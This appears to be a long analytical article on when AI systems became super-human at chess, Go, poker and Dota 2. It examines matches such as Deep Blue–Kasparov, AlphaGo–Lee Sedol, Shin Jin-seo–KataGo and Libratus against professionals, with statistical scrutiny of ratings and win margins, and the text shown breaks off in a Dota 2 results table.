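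Accounts also differ on the playing strength required for the second prize. AAAI describes the target as international master status, while Time magazine called it a grandmaster rating, one title higher. The difference between the US and FIDE rating scales may explain the discrepancy. Hsu estimated that US ratings were 70 to 100 points higher than FIDE's. A US rating of 2500 would then be about 2400 to 2430 on FIDE's scale, which is international master level. Deep Thought's 2660 would be about 2560 to 2590, above the grandmaster threshold of 2500.

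Luck can easily shift a performance rating over 25 games by 70 or 80 points. Deep Thought had also played 42 rated games, so its developers could claim the prize with its best run of 25. Only three of the 42 were against grandmasters. It won one and lost two, one of them because of a bug. The best evidence of its strength was a tournament in November 1988, where it scored 6½ out of 8, tied for first place and beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) also reports a win that August over Igor Ivanov, an international master generally considered as strong as an average grandmaster.

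Hsu put Garry Kasparov, the world champion, at 2830 to 2860 on the US scale. Deep Thought was rated 170 to 200 points lower, so it could expect to score about 25% against him. They played two fast games in 1989, and Kasparov won both.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Hsu and his fellow student Murray Campbell moved to IBM, where they developed Deep Blue. In February 1996 it played Kasparov in Philadelphia and won the first game, making him the first reigning champion to lose to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then found weaknesses in its play, won three of the other five games, drew two, and took the match 4–2.

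Deep Blue was considerably stronger by the rematch in New York in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as in 1996, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on its chess knowledge since the previous August. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also credit a search that looked further ahead in critical lines and a database of grandmaster games. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws.

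By the Elo formula, the 1996 score puts Kasparov 120 points ahead of that year's machine, and the 1997 score puts the improved machine 58 points ahead of him. Luck would typically shift an estimate from six such games by about 100 points. The 1997 result is therefore consistent with Deep Blue being clearly stronger than Kasparov, equal to him, or somewhat weaker.

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes two moments that decided the score. In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn, as chess players on the internet soon discovered. In the sixth, he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves. A draw in either game would have made the match 3–3, and draws in both would have given Kasparov a 3½–2½ win.

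Schaeffer and Plaat answered "No, at least not yet" to the question of whether a computer now played better than the best human. They thought Kasparov had played better chess than Deep Blue but failed to convert his chances, which is a weak reason because turning a good position into a win is part of playing well. Their stronger reason was that Deep Blue had never had to qualify by beating other leading grandmasters, since IBM had paid for a match with Kasparov. They thought a positional player such as Anatoly Karpov might have given it trouble. A program has to beat every style of play to be better than all humans, and Deep Blue had shown only that it could compete with Kasparov.

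Kasparov also prepared badly. He assumed Deep Blue would play much like commercial programs, and he chose openings as Black that he rarely used against people. He asked for a ten-game rematch, but IBM retired the machine, so nobody found out how he would have done once he knew how it played.

In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He won the second and third games with slow play that built up advantages beyond the program's search, and later lost one game through a blunder. Kasparov drew two shorter matches against programs in 2003. These results show that five years after Deep Blue's win, the best players were still about even with the best programs available to them. They do not show that Deep Blue was weaker than the champions, because these programs ran on ordinary computers and searched far fewer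 positions. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, and no world champion has played a major match on even terms since. The encyclopedia's date of about 1997 for super-human chess is therefore early, and AI Impacts' date of 2006 is better supported.

### Engine lists and their human reference

Rating lists for chess programs began as an attempt to tell buyers of chess computers how the machines compared with human players. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, founded in 1984, played the programs against each other at tournament speed. It used some games against people to set the overall level of the list, moving every rating up or down by the same amount.

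According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the association had to lower the whole list repeatedly, by 49 points in 1985, then by another 23, and by about 20 more in 1986. The programs lost about 90 points without playing any worse. AI Impacts used this list to date when a program's rating passed Kasparov's. At the rate programs were improving, an error of 90 points in the list would move that date by two years.

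Games against people stopped being useful for measuring the strength of chess programs as the programs improved. By 2020 the best program on the Swedish list was rated 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's record rating. If the two scales matched, Carlsen could expect about two points from 100 games, and one more or one fewer draw would change the estimated gap by around 50 points. Games between programs of similar strength are much more informative, and computers can play them day and night. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) includes a rating list for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, based on 800,876 games between 558 programs. The leader, Torch, is rated 4090, with a margin of error of ten points either way.

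That margin measures Torch against other programs, not against people. Rating lists also disagree about how far the top engines are above weaker ones. In the forum post *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the grandmaster and chess programmer Larry Kaufman compares two lists that match at about 3500. For engines as strong as good human amateurs, around 2100 to 2400, one list's ratings are 200 to 250 points higher, so its gap between those engines and a 3500 engine is smaller by the same amount. He attributes this to the different statistical programs that turn results into ratings. He suspects that the truth is somewhere in between and asks strong players for their opinions.

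Some people still try to link engine ratings to human ones. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates engines through controlled matches against each other, and also runs engines as bots on Lichess to connect those ratings to a scale that people know. According to its website, the two scales are not directly comparable. The method works best for weaker engines, which still lose games to people.

### AlphaGo's matches

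In *ComputerChess History* (1990), Ken Thompson hoped that Go would be the fruit fly of AI "where chess has failed". Go programs were then far too weak for any professional to take seriously. When DeepMind started work on AlphaGo in about 2014, the best programs still needed several free stones to beat a professional.

AlphaGo learned from about 30 million moves in recorded human games, then improved by playing against itself. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and both guided a Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind tested successive versions against people, always on the full board and without a handicap.

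| Opponent | Date | Score for AlphaGo | Thinking time per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, European champion | October 2015 | 5–0 | 1 hour, then 30 seconds a move |
| Lee Sedol, one of the world's best | March 2016 | 4–1 | 2 hours, then 60 seconds a move |
| Dozens of professionals, online | December 2016 – January 2017 | 60–0 | Mostly 20 or 30 seconds a move |
| Ke Jie, ranked first | May 2017 | 3–0 | 3 hours, then 60 seconds a move |

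Fan Hui was a two-dan professional, well below the best players in East Asia. He also played five informal games at a faster pace and won two of them. AlphaGo won eight of the ten games overall.

AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol when Lee played an unexpected 78th move and went on to win. The program had assigned the move a very low probability and responded badly. Three months later, Aja Huang of DeepMind said the team had fixed the weakness. Lee remains the only person to have beaten AlphaGo in an official game.

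The online games began on December 29, 2016, when an unknown player joined a Korean Go server and started beating professionals in about ten games a day. The player, who mostly used the name Master, then moved to a Chinese server and beat many world champions, including Ke Jie three times. After losing to Master, the former champion Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it. On January 4, DeepMind confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

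Master then won all three of its slow-paced games against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. It also beat a team of five leading professionals who could discuss their moves. The team was a harder test than any single champion because its members could catch one another's mistakes.

### One scale for the program and the professionals

In a January 2016 paper in *Nature*, DeepMind rated AlphaGo using a tournament between programs, with about five seconds a move. It fitted Elo ratings to the results by a method like Bradley-Terry fitting. To relate these ratings to human ones, it included AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and fixed his rating at 2908, his rating as a professional. The large version of AlphaGo that played him was rated about 3140. The gap implies an expected score of about 80%, the same as AlphaGo's actual score in their ten games.

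The October 2017 paper in *Nature* extended the scale to AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The paper again based its ratings on games between programs, along with the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. DeepMind explained that without the human matches the ratings would have been unrealistically high, because a program can learn to beat earlier copies of itself without improving as much against other opponents.

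| Version | Rating | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 60–0 against professionals, 3–0 against Ke Jie |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

Games against humans give some support for the lower part of this scale. An 80% score implies a gap of 241 points, which would put Lee Sedol at about 3500. AlphaGo Master is rated over 1,300 points higher, which implies that it would lose to him about once in 2,500 games. No human result can confirm a gap that large. By the same kind of interval as before, 60 wins out of 60 are consistent with any true win rate above about 94%, which corresponds to a lead of more than about 480 points. The remaining 800 or so points come from games between programs.

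AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 is even more of an extrapolation, because the program never played a professional. The rating depends on its results against AlphaGo Master, Master's results against earlier versions, and the assumption that rating gaps between programs add up in the same way as gaps between people. It is good evidence that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Master, but poor evidence for the formula's prediction that a professional rated 3600 would score one point in about 9,000 games.

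By December 2017 DeepMind no longer needed human opponents to measure its programs. AlphaZero, a more general version of the same method, learned chess and shogi as well as Go, and DeepMind tested it against the strongest programs in each. In a later match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so the result showed that AlphaZero was super-human at chess, even though the exact gap between Stockfish and people was uncertain.

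### Did AlphaGo become super-human in 2016 or 2017?

Popular accounts usually date super-human play in Go to Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016. The encyclopedia's editors and Grace choose 2017. The definition requires the program to be better than all humans, including Ke Jie.

The evidence that AlphaGo was super-human in 2016 is five games against Lee Sedol, whom some rankings placed fourth. A player exactly as strong as Lee would beat him 4–1 or better in 19% of such matches, so the result does not rule out that Lee was as good as AlphaGo. If AlphaGo's lead over him was about 240 points, it was probably ahead of Ke Jie too, because the best few professionals were much closer together than that. But the lead could have been far smaller, and game four had revealed a weakness that other professionals might have learned to exploit. AlphaGo was at least among the best players in the world in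 2016, but nobody had shown that it was better than all of them.

Ke Jie's 0–3 defeat does not prove on its own that AlphaGo was super-human, since an equally strong player would win all three games 12.5% of the time. The 60 online games are much stronger evidence. If each opponent had been AlphaGo's equal, the chance of 60 straight wins would have been less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>. But those games were played at a few seconds a move, which hurts people more than computers. The slow games against Ke Jie and the team of five reduce that doubt, though there were only four. The results show that AlphaGo was super-human at fast Go by the first week of January 2017 and almost certainly at slow Go by May.

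### Handicap stones as a second scale

Go players use handicap stones to balance games between unequal opponents. The stones can still measure the gap in strength when a program wins every game played without them. The weaker player takes Black, and the gap is the number of stones at which each side wins about half the games.

In 2016, DeepMind used handicap games to estimate how much stronger AlphaGo was than other Go programs. Running on one computer, AlphaGo won all but one of about 500 even games against them, a score too close to perfect for estimating the gap. When its opponents started with four stones, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the best of these programs, and DeepMind could estimate the gap from that score.

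Which side receives the handicap also shows the progress of Go programs. In 2013 Crazy Stone needed a four-stone handicap to beat Yoshio Ishida, a nine-dan professional. Since AlphaGo, professionals have received the handicap when playing against programs.

Handicap stones in Go do not convert into Elo points at a fixed rate. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee another three. On the 2017 scale, the rating gaps between these programs were 595 and 1,119 points, so a stone was worth about 200 points at the lower level and about 370 at the higher one. A stone is also worth more points at higher levels among human players, but these figures come from games between related programs and may not hold for people.

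A handicap also changes how each side plays. Black starts ahead and can play safely, while White has to create complications. A program trained mostly on even games may be worse at catching up than at holding a lead.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the Korea Baduk Association marked the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match with a three-game series in Seoul between Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, and KataGo. KataGo is a free program by the American computer scientist David Wu and uses methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's. Shin received a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts at about 18 points of territory. He had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), could not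 calculate during Shin's turns.

| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | KataGo won when Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 | July 19 | Shin won by 4½ points after 290 moves |
| 3 | July 21 | Shin won by 11½ points after 221 moves |

At the start of each game, a computer estimate gave Shin a 99% chance of winning. That figure must apply to a player as strong as the program, because Shin lost the first game from the same position. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) attributes that loss to a serious mistake in the lower right corner. In the second game he played a memorized sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game. In the third he avoided fights and built territory, and the estimate never fell below 95%.

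The result surprised people who knew how strong the programs were. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reported that Shin had never beaten a similar program in practice with two stones. According to The Korea Times (2026), many experts would have considered one win a success, and some analysts had suggested that he might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months. Commentator Park Jung-sang, a nine-dan professional, thought that even three stones would have been difficult if professionals had not spent ten years learning from AI.

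Some headlines left out Shin's handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and that of the International Business Times report on the final game. Before the match, Shin had said that beating AI in an even game was impossible at the time. Since 2022, people have beaten KataGo without a handicap, but by exploiting particular blind spots rather than playing better Go. KataGo therefore remains super-human despite Shin's win. Shin did not compare his win with Lee Sedol's in 2016, which came in an even game.

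Shin was also cautious about the score, telling reporters, "I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo" with two stones. Three games are weak evidence, since a player with only a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. The right handicap could therefore be two stones, three, or possibly one.

Even so, the series is a useful check on the extrapolated ratings. If a stone is worth between 200 and 370 points, two stones are worth about 400 to 740, which is about a third to just over half of AlphaGo Master's 1,300-point lead over Lee Sedol on DeepMind's scale. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because Shin is a stronger player than Lee was in 2016 and KataGo had little thinking time. But a smaller gap is what one would expect if games between programs exaggerate their lead over people. A longer series,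 in which the organizers add or remove a stone whenever one side keeps winning, would measure the gap better. Shin declined to say whether a rematch should change the handicap.

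## Poker: super-human play without a rating list

Poker has no handicap stones and no equivalent of FIDE's rating list, so researchers testing programs at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em had to find strong opponents by reputation and measure the results in chips.

Counting wins, as Elo does, would not work in poker, because a good player often gives up many small pots and wins a few large ones. A rating list would have to count money instead, and money depends on the stakes. A player who wins 5% of a big blind per hand makes 10 cents a hand when the big blind is $2, and $10 a hand when it is $200. Players also choose their opponents. A professional can leave an online table when someone stronger sits down, and a mediocre player who finds weak opponents may have better results than a champion who plays other champions.

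Measuring winnings in mbb/hand removes the effect of the stakes but not of the opponents. For reference, *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) notes that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, alternately giving up the big blind (1,000) and the small blind (500).

### How many hands it takes

Professionals consider a margin of 50 mbb/hand sizable, but luck makes it very hard to detect. In *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a program played itself for a million hands, with each player starting every hand with 100 big blinds. The result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds, 260 times that margin. Over *n* hands, the standard error of the average is about 13/√*n* big blinds.

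To pass the usual 5% test, the average has to be at least 1.64 times this uncertainty. For a margin of 0.05 big blinds per hand (50 mbb/hand), √*n* must be about 1.64 × 13 / 0.05, or 426, which means about 180,000 hands. A player with that true margin would still pass only half the time. An 80% chance of passing takes about 420,000 hands, or a year of full-time work at 200 hands an hour.

| Hands played | Uncertainty in the average (mbb/hand) | Chance that a player with a 50 mbb/hand edge is ahead |
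|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 411 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 130 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 41 | 89% |
| 420,000 | 20 | 99% |

The two-player matches described below needed somewhat more hands than this because players started each hand with 200 big blinds, which allows larger pots.

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

In April and May 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands at a casino in Pittsburgh against four specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em: Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. Ganzfried (2015), one of the program's three developers, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*.

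The organizers used *mirrored hands* to reduce luck. They split the professionals into two pairs and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. Whatever cards one partner held against Claudico, Claudico held against the other. Suppose one partner has two aces against Claudico's two kings and wins $5,000, while in the other room Claudico has the aces and wins $10,000. Each side held the better cards once, but Claudico came out $5,000 ahead. Some luck remains, because the two games can diverge after the first bet and a bluff can come at a good or a bad moment.

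The chips had no cash value. Each professional received $10,000, and the four shared another $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the worst result among them. By this formula, Li, who won the most, earned about $44,700, and Les, who came last, earned only the $10,000. The scheme gave everyone a reason to play well, but it rewarded them for beating one another, so if all four had lost the same amount to Claudico, each would still have received $25,000.

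Together the professionals won 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb/hand. The university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie". The Robot Report reported that claim alongside the professionals' lead of 7,327 big blinds. Ganzfried called the result a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

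The disagreement comes partly from whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. If the standard deviation of a single hand was about 14 big blinds, as the published figures for Claudico's successor imply, the standard error over 80,000 hands was about 50 mbb/hand. Players no better than Claudico would then win by 92 mbb/hand or more about 3% of the time. A two-sided test also counts equally large losses, which doubles this to about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

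Whichever test is right, "tie" is a poor description, because the match did not show that the two sides were equal. It was too short to prove that the humans were better, but the result is consistent with any true margin from about 5 mbb/hand in Claudico's favor to about 190 in the professionals' favor, and the most likely value is nearly twice what a professional considers sizable. Polk considered Claudico a good player, but not a top one.

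### The three parts of Libratus

Some of Claudico's worst mistakes came from rounding bet sizes. No-limit hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, so the developers had solved a smaller version of the game with only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet an amount outside this list, Claudico treated it as a nearby amount on the list and then miscalculated the pot. In one hand it folded after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because it was calculating as if it had put in about 7,000. It needed about a 25% chance of winning to justify calling, and it had about 33% against the cards its opponent held.

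To deal with this problem, its successor, Libratus, used three separate modules, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018).

The first module produced a *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified game that grouped similar bets and similar hands. This reduced 2.4 billion possible situations in the last betting round to 1.25 million groups. The program played this game against itself and adjusted its strategy based on regret, as Cepheus had done for limit hold'em.

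Libratus followed the blueprint in the first two of the four betting rounds, where the blueprint was very detailed. From the third round on, the second module solved the rest of the hand again during play, without grouping any cards. Solving part of a game this way is harder in poker than in chess because the best strategy for one part of a poker game can depend on parts the players never reach (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*).

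In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a program assumes that its opponent will choose each option a third of the time, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. A real opponent would switch to paper. Libratus avoided this kind of mistake by giving an imaginary opponent a choice, for every hand it might hold, between taking what that hand was worth under the blueprint and playing on against the new strategy. If the new strategy let a hand earn more than its blueprint value, the imaginary opponent would play on, and the calculation would correct the strategy.

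Whenever an opponent bet an amount that was not on the list, Libratus re-solved the rest of the hand with that exact amount included. In a small test game, this cut exploitability to 119 mbb/hand, from 1,465 when such bets were rounded to a listed amount. In the full game, the blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the leading earlier program, by 8 mbb/hand, a difference that luck could explain. With the second module added, Libratus won by 63 mbb/hand.

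At night, the third module identified the first-round bet sizes that the professionals used most and that were furthest from any size on the list. By morning it had usually calculated proper responses to three of them and added the responses to the blueprint. It did not exploit the professionals' habits.

### Libratus against the professionals

In January 2017 Kim and Les returned to Pittsburgh with two other specialists, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They played 120,000 mirrored hands in 20 days. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), a paper on poker statistics, reports that they played from morning to evening. Each player was guaranteed $20,000 of the $200,000 prize fund, and the rest was again divided according to results. Bettors initially offered odds of about four to one against the program.

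Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb/hand. The table gives each professional's result against both programs, assuming that the professionals played equal shares of the hands.

| Professional | Against Claudico, 2015 | Against Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | +529,033 chips (+265 mbb/hand) | – |
| Doug Polk | +213,671 (+107) | – |
| Dong Kim | +70,491 (+35) | −85,649 (−29) |
| Jason Les | −80,482 (−40) | −880,087 (−293) |
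| Daniel McAulay | – | −277,657 (−93) |
| Jimmy Chou | – | −522,857 (−174) |
| All four | +732,713 (+92) | −1,766,250 (−147) |

Brown and Sandholm calculate a probability of 0.0002 that luck would produce the overall margin. They note that this treats the hands as independent, although both sides changed their play during the match. This matters little here, because the margin is about three and a half times the uncertainty.

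The individual results are much less certain. Libratus finished ahead of all four players, but over 30,000 hands the uncertainty for one player is about 80 mbb/hand. A player exactly as good as Libratus would do as badly as Kim did more than a third of the time. Because the hands were mirrored, good cards for one player were bad cards for the partner, so pair totals are fairer than individual totals. In 2015, Li finished far ahead of his partner, Kim, but this may have been partly because of the cards.

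Kim and Les played both programs, so they can serve as a rough link between them, as the six rated players did at the 1972 Brazilian chess championship. Together they broke almost exactly even against Claudico and lost about 161 mbb/hand to Libratus. The difference between those results has an uncertainty of about 90 mbb/hand, so it suggests that Libratus was much stronger than Claudico but is weak evidence by itself.

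The nightly repairs complicate the measurement because they changed Libratus slightly during the match. The professionals studied its play in the evenings to look for weaknesses, and the developers' software used what they found to choose what to work on. The match therefore measured a program that was improving with a supercomputer's help while its opponents tried to learn. Someone playing a frozen copy might have done better after 20 days. However, the repairs were general improvements that would have helped against anyone.

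### Removing luck with AIVAT

Mirrored hands require two people for every deal. *AIVAT*, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, reduces luck by calculation instead. It starts from the chips won in a hand and corrects for each lucky or unlucky event:

correction = average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it

Suppose a hand is worth an average of +1 big blind to the program before the last card, and two equally likely cards would make it worth +9 or −7. If the good card comes and the program wins 10, the correction is 1 − 9 = −8 and the hand counts as +2. If the bad card comes and the program loses 5, the correction is 1 − (−7) = +8 and the hand counts as +3. The two results differ by 15 big blinds before the corrections and by one after them.

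The same correction applies to the program's own random choices. If it bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, the researchers know that probability and can correct for bluffs that happened to come at a good moment. The opponent cannot see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT also averages the result over all the hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely each was given its play.

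The estimated values can come from any source, even a weak program. Each correction compares an estimate with the average of the estimates for everything that could have happened, so the corrections average zero over many hands, whatever the estimates are. Bad estimates leave more luck in the result but do not favor either side, and players cannot improve their measured results by changing style to suit the method.

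In Burch and colleagues' tests, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands. With better estimates for their program, DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 85%. At that level, detecting a margin of 50 mbb/hand takes about 9,500 hands instead of 420,000. AIVAT cannot correct for a human's random choices, because nobody knows how often that person would have bluffed.

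### DeepStack and its 33 professionals

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, played its matches in November and December 2016, a few weeks before Libratus. It computed its strategy at each decision rather than storing one for the whole game. It solved the next few moves and used a neural network, trained on millions of random poker situations, to estimate the value of what came after them.

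DeepStack's developers recruited self-described professionals through the International Federation of Poker. Thirty-three players from 17 countries took part. Each was supposed to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, but only 11 finished. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/hand in chips and 486 ± 40 mbb/hand after AIVAT (95% margins of error).

AIVAT changed some of the individual results completely. The table shows four of the players who finished, with the 95% margin of error.

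| Player | Result in chips (mbb/hand) | Result after AIVAT (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | +515 ± 575 | −70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | +65 ± 648 | −126 ± 103 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | +87 ± 753 | −411 ± 138 |
| Phil Laak | −774 ± 677 | −212 ± 143 |

Sturc won chips at ten times the rate that professionals consider sizable, but according to AIVAT he was probably losing slightly. He was the only one of the 11 players whom DeepStack did not beat by a statistically significant margin.

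DeepStack won by 486 mbb/hand and Libratus by 147, but this does not make DeepStack the stronger program, because the margin depends on the opponents' mistakes and DeepStack's opponents made more of them. After AIVAT adjustment, three of the 33 had lost significantly more than the 750 mbb/hand they would have lost by folding every hand. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, stress that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the two-player game and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. Both points are fair, even coming from rivals.

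The prizes may also have encouraged risky play. Only the top three finishers received money, between 1,250 and 5,000 Canadian dollars, so anyone far behind had little reason to play carefully or to finish. DeepStack was the first program shown to beat professionals at this game, but Libratus beat much stronger ones.

### Six players and no unbeatable strategy

In two-player poker, an optimal strategy is one player's part of an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Following it protects a player from losing on average. Most people play poker at tables of more than two, where equilibria still exist but following one no longer gives that protection.

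*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different equilibrium and take their place in it, two of them may end up side by side. In multiplayer poker, too, a player who follows one equilibrium cannot rely on the others to follow the same one.

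Brown and Sandholm therefore set their program Pluribus the practical goal of consistently beating leading professionals. Like Libratus, it combined a self-play blueprint with search during play, but it searched only a limited distance ahead. Beyond that point, it considered four strategies each player might follow: the blueprint and three variants that fold, call or raise more often. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents.

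In the first experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days at tables with five professionals from a pool of 13, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. The players knew one another only by fixed aliases, so they could learn an opponent's habits without knowing who that opponent was. Brown and Sandholm (2019) say in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they made no effort to hide which player was Pluribus. The professionals earned $0.40 to $1.60 a hand, depending on results.

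After adjustment with AIVAT, Pluribus won 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. Facebook AI, where Brown worked, put this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, and said professionals consider that margin decisive. The win rate is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and a player no better than its opponents would do this well about 2.8% of the time. The professionals' result against Claudico, which Carnegie Mellon had called a tie, was about as strong statistically. Pluribus's result counted as significant because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which does not count equally large losses.

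A win at a six-player table also shows less than a win in a two-player match, because chips lost by one weak player go to the other five, and several of them can profit. Pluribus's profit shows that it was better than the average of its opponents, but the best professional in the pool might have won more. Brown and Sandholm could not check this because AIVAT does not work well for individual humans in this setting.

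The second experiment avoided this problem by seating one professional at a time with five copies of Pluribus, so there were no weaker humans to win from. To reduce luck, the researchers replayed each hand with a sixth copy in the professional's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the professional's. Darren Elias, who had won four World Poker Tour titles, lost 40 mbb/hand over 5,000 hands, with a standard error of 22. Chris Ferguson, the 2000 World Series of Poker champion, lost 25 with a standard error of 20, a loss that luck could explain. Together they lost an average of 32, with a standard error of 15.

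A program no better than its opponents would do this well across the two experiments combined only about 0.2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for Pluribus's success. The evidence that it was better than any particular opponent is thin.

### Who were the best players?

Carnegie Mellon said in a 2015 press release that all four of Claudico's opponents ranked among the world's top ten specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, but no federation had ranked them. Ganzfried traces the claim to lists that players posted on Twitter, including one where Polk put himself first, Kim second and Li third. Les was in the top ten if people had correctly guessed his online screen name.

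Ganzfried describes the evidence behind such lists as partly objective. Players notice who beats whom over many hands, and who leaves the table when a particular rival sits down. Someone who disputes a ranking can also challenge a higher-ranked player to a match. In February 2015 Kim beat Nick Frame, who had published his own list, by 139 mbb/hand over 15,000 hands. Polk had earlier beaten another professional, Ben Sulsky, by 247 mbb/hand, also over 15,000 hands.

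These challenge matches are too short to measure skill precisely. With an estimated standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 15,000 hands is about 106 mbb/hand. A player equal to Frame would beat him by as much as Kim did about one time in ten. Polk's win is better evidence, since an equal player would do as well only about 1% of the time. By the standard that made Claudico's loss a tie, Kim's win would also be a tie.

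The top players' opinions of one another are still some evidence of skill, since the players risk their own money on these judgments and others also ranked Polk first. But such lists are much less precise than FIDE ratings, and they don't measure how far the first player is ahead of the tenth.

Libratus never played Polk or Li, the first and third players on Polk's list. Polk's match with Sulsky suggests that leading professionals can differ by more than Libratus's winning margin of 147 mbb/hand, so the margin alone does not rule out that somebody could have beaten it. That is unlikely, however, because Libratus aimed for an equilibrium, and Polk could have won only by finding large gaps between its play and one. Four specialists had looked for such gaps for 20 days, with their pay depending on it, and had lost heavily. The game is too big for anybody to calculate how large the remaining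 gaps were, and earlier programs had turned out to have enormous ones.

Libratus's results are therefore good evidence for the super-human label in two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and better evidence than AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol were for Go. DeepStack's results alone would justify only the high-human label, since they show that it could beat most people who call themselves professionals.

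The super-human label is probably right for Pluribus, but it is less well supported. Brown told Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019) that he would certainly call its performance super-human. The pool of 13 included Linus Loeliger, whom many players consider the best in the world at six-player cash games, but he shared his tables with four other people, and his result is too uncertain to compare with the program's. Players qualified for the pool by winning $1 million, which is also a loose test of skill because it depends on stakes and luck, and one large tournament win can be enough.

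## Dota 2: beating the champions at a reduced game

Poker has no rating list, so strong opponents for Pluribus had to be chosen by their winnings. Dota 2 has a yearly world championship, The International, so OpenAI could test its program, OpenAI Five, against a team that held the title. In April 2019 the program beat that team, OG, 2–0. But the match used a reduced version of Dota 2 with 17 of its 117 characters, and the program received the state of the game as data instead of as screen images.

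Each of the ten players controls one character, called a *hero*, with its own abilities. The teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other's base, usually after about 45 minutes. Small computer-controlled units called creeps march constantly toward the enemy base. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. Before the game, the teams take turns picking heroes in the *draft*.

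OpenAI's team was five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. The network learned entirely by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat older strategies. OpenAI (2019) estimated that by the time of the OG match, the network had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months.

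### From two losses to a 2–0 win

Berner and colleagues list the program's main matches against strong players in a table, which leaves out a few early games against OpenAI staff and audience members.

| Date | Opponent | Program's wins–losses | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Semi-professionals | 2–1 | Public |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Private |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Public, at The International |
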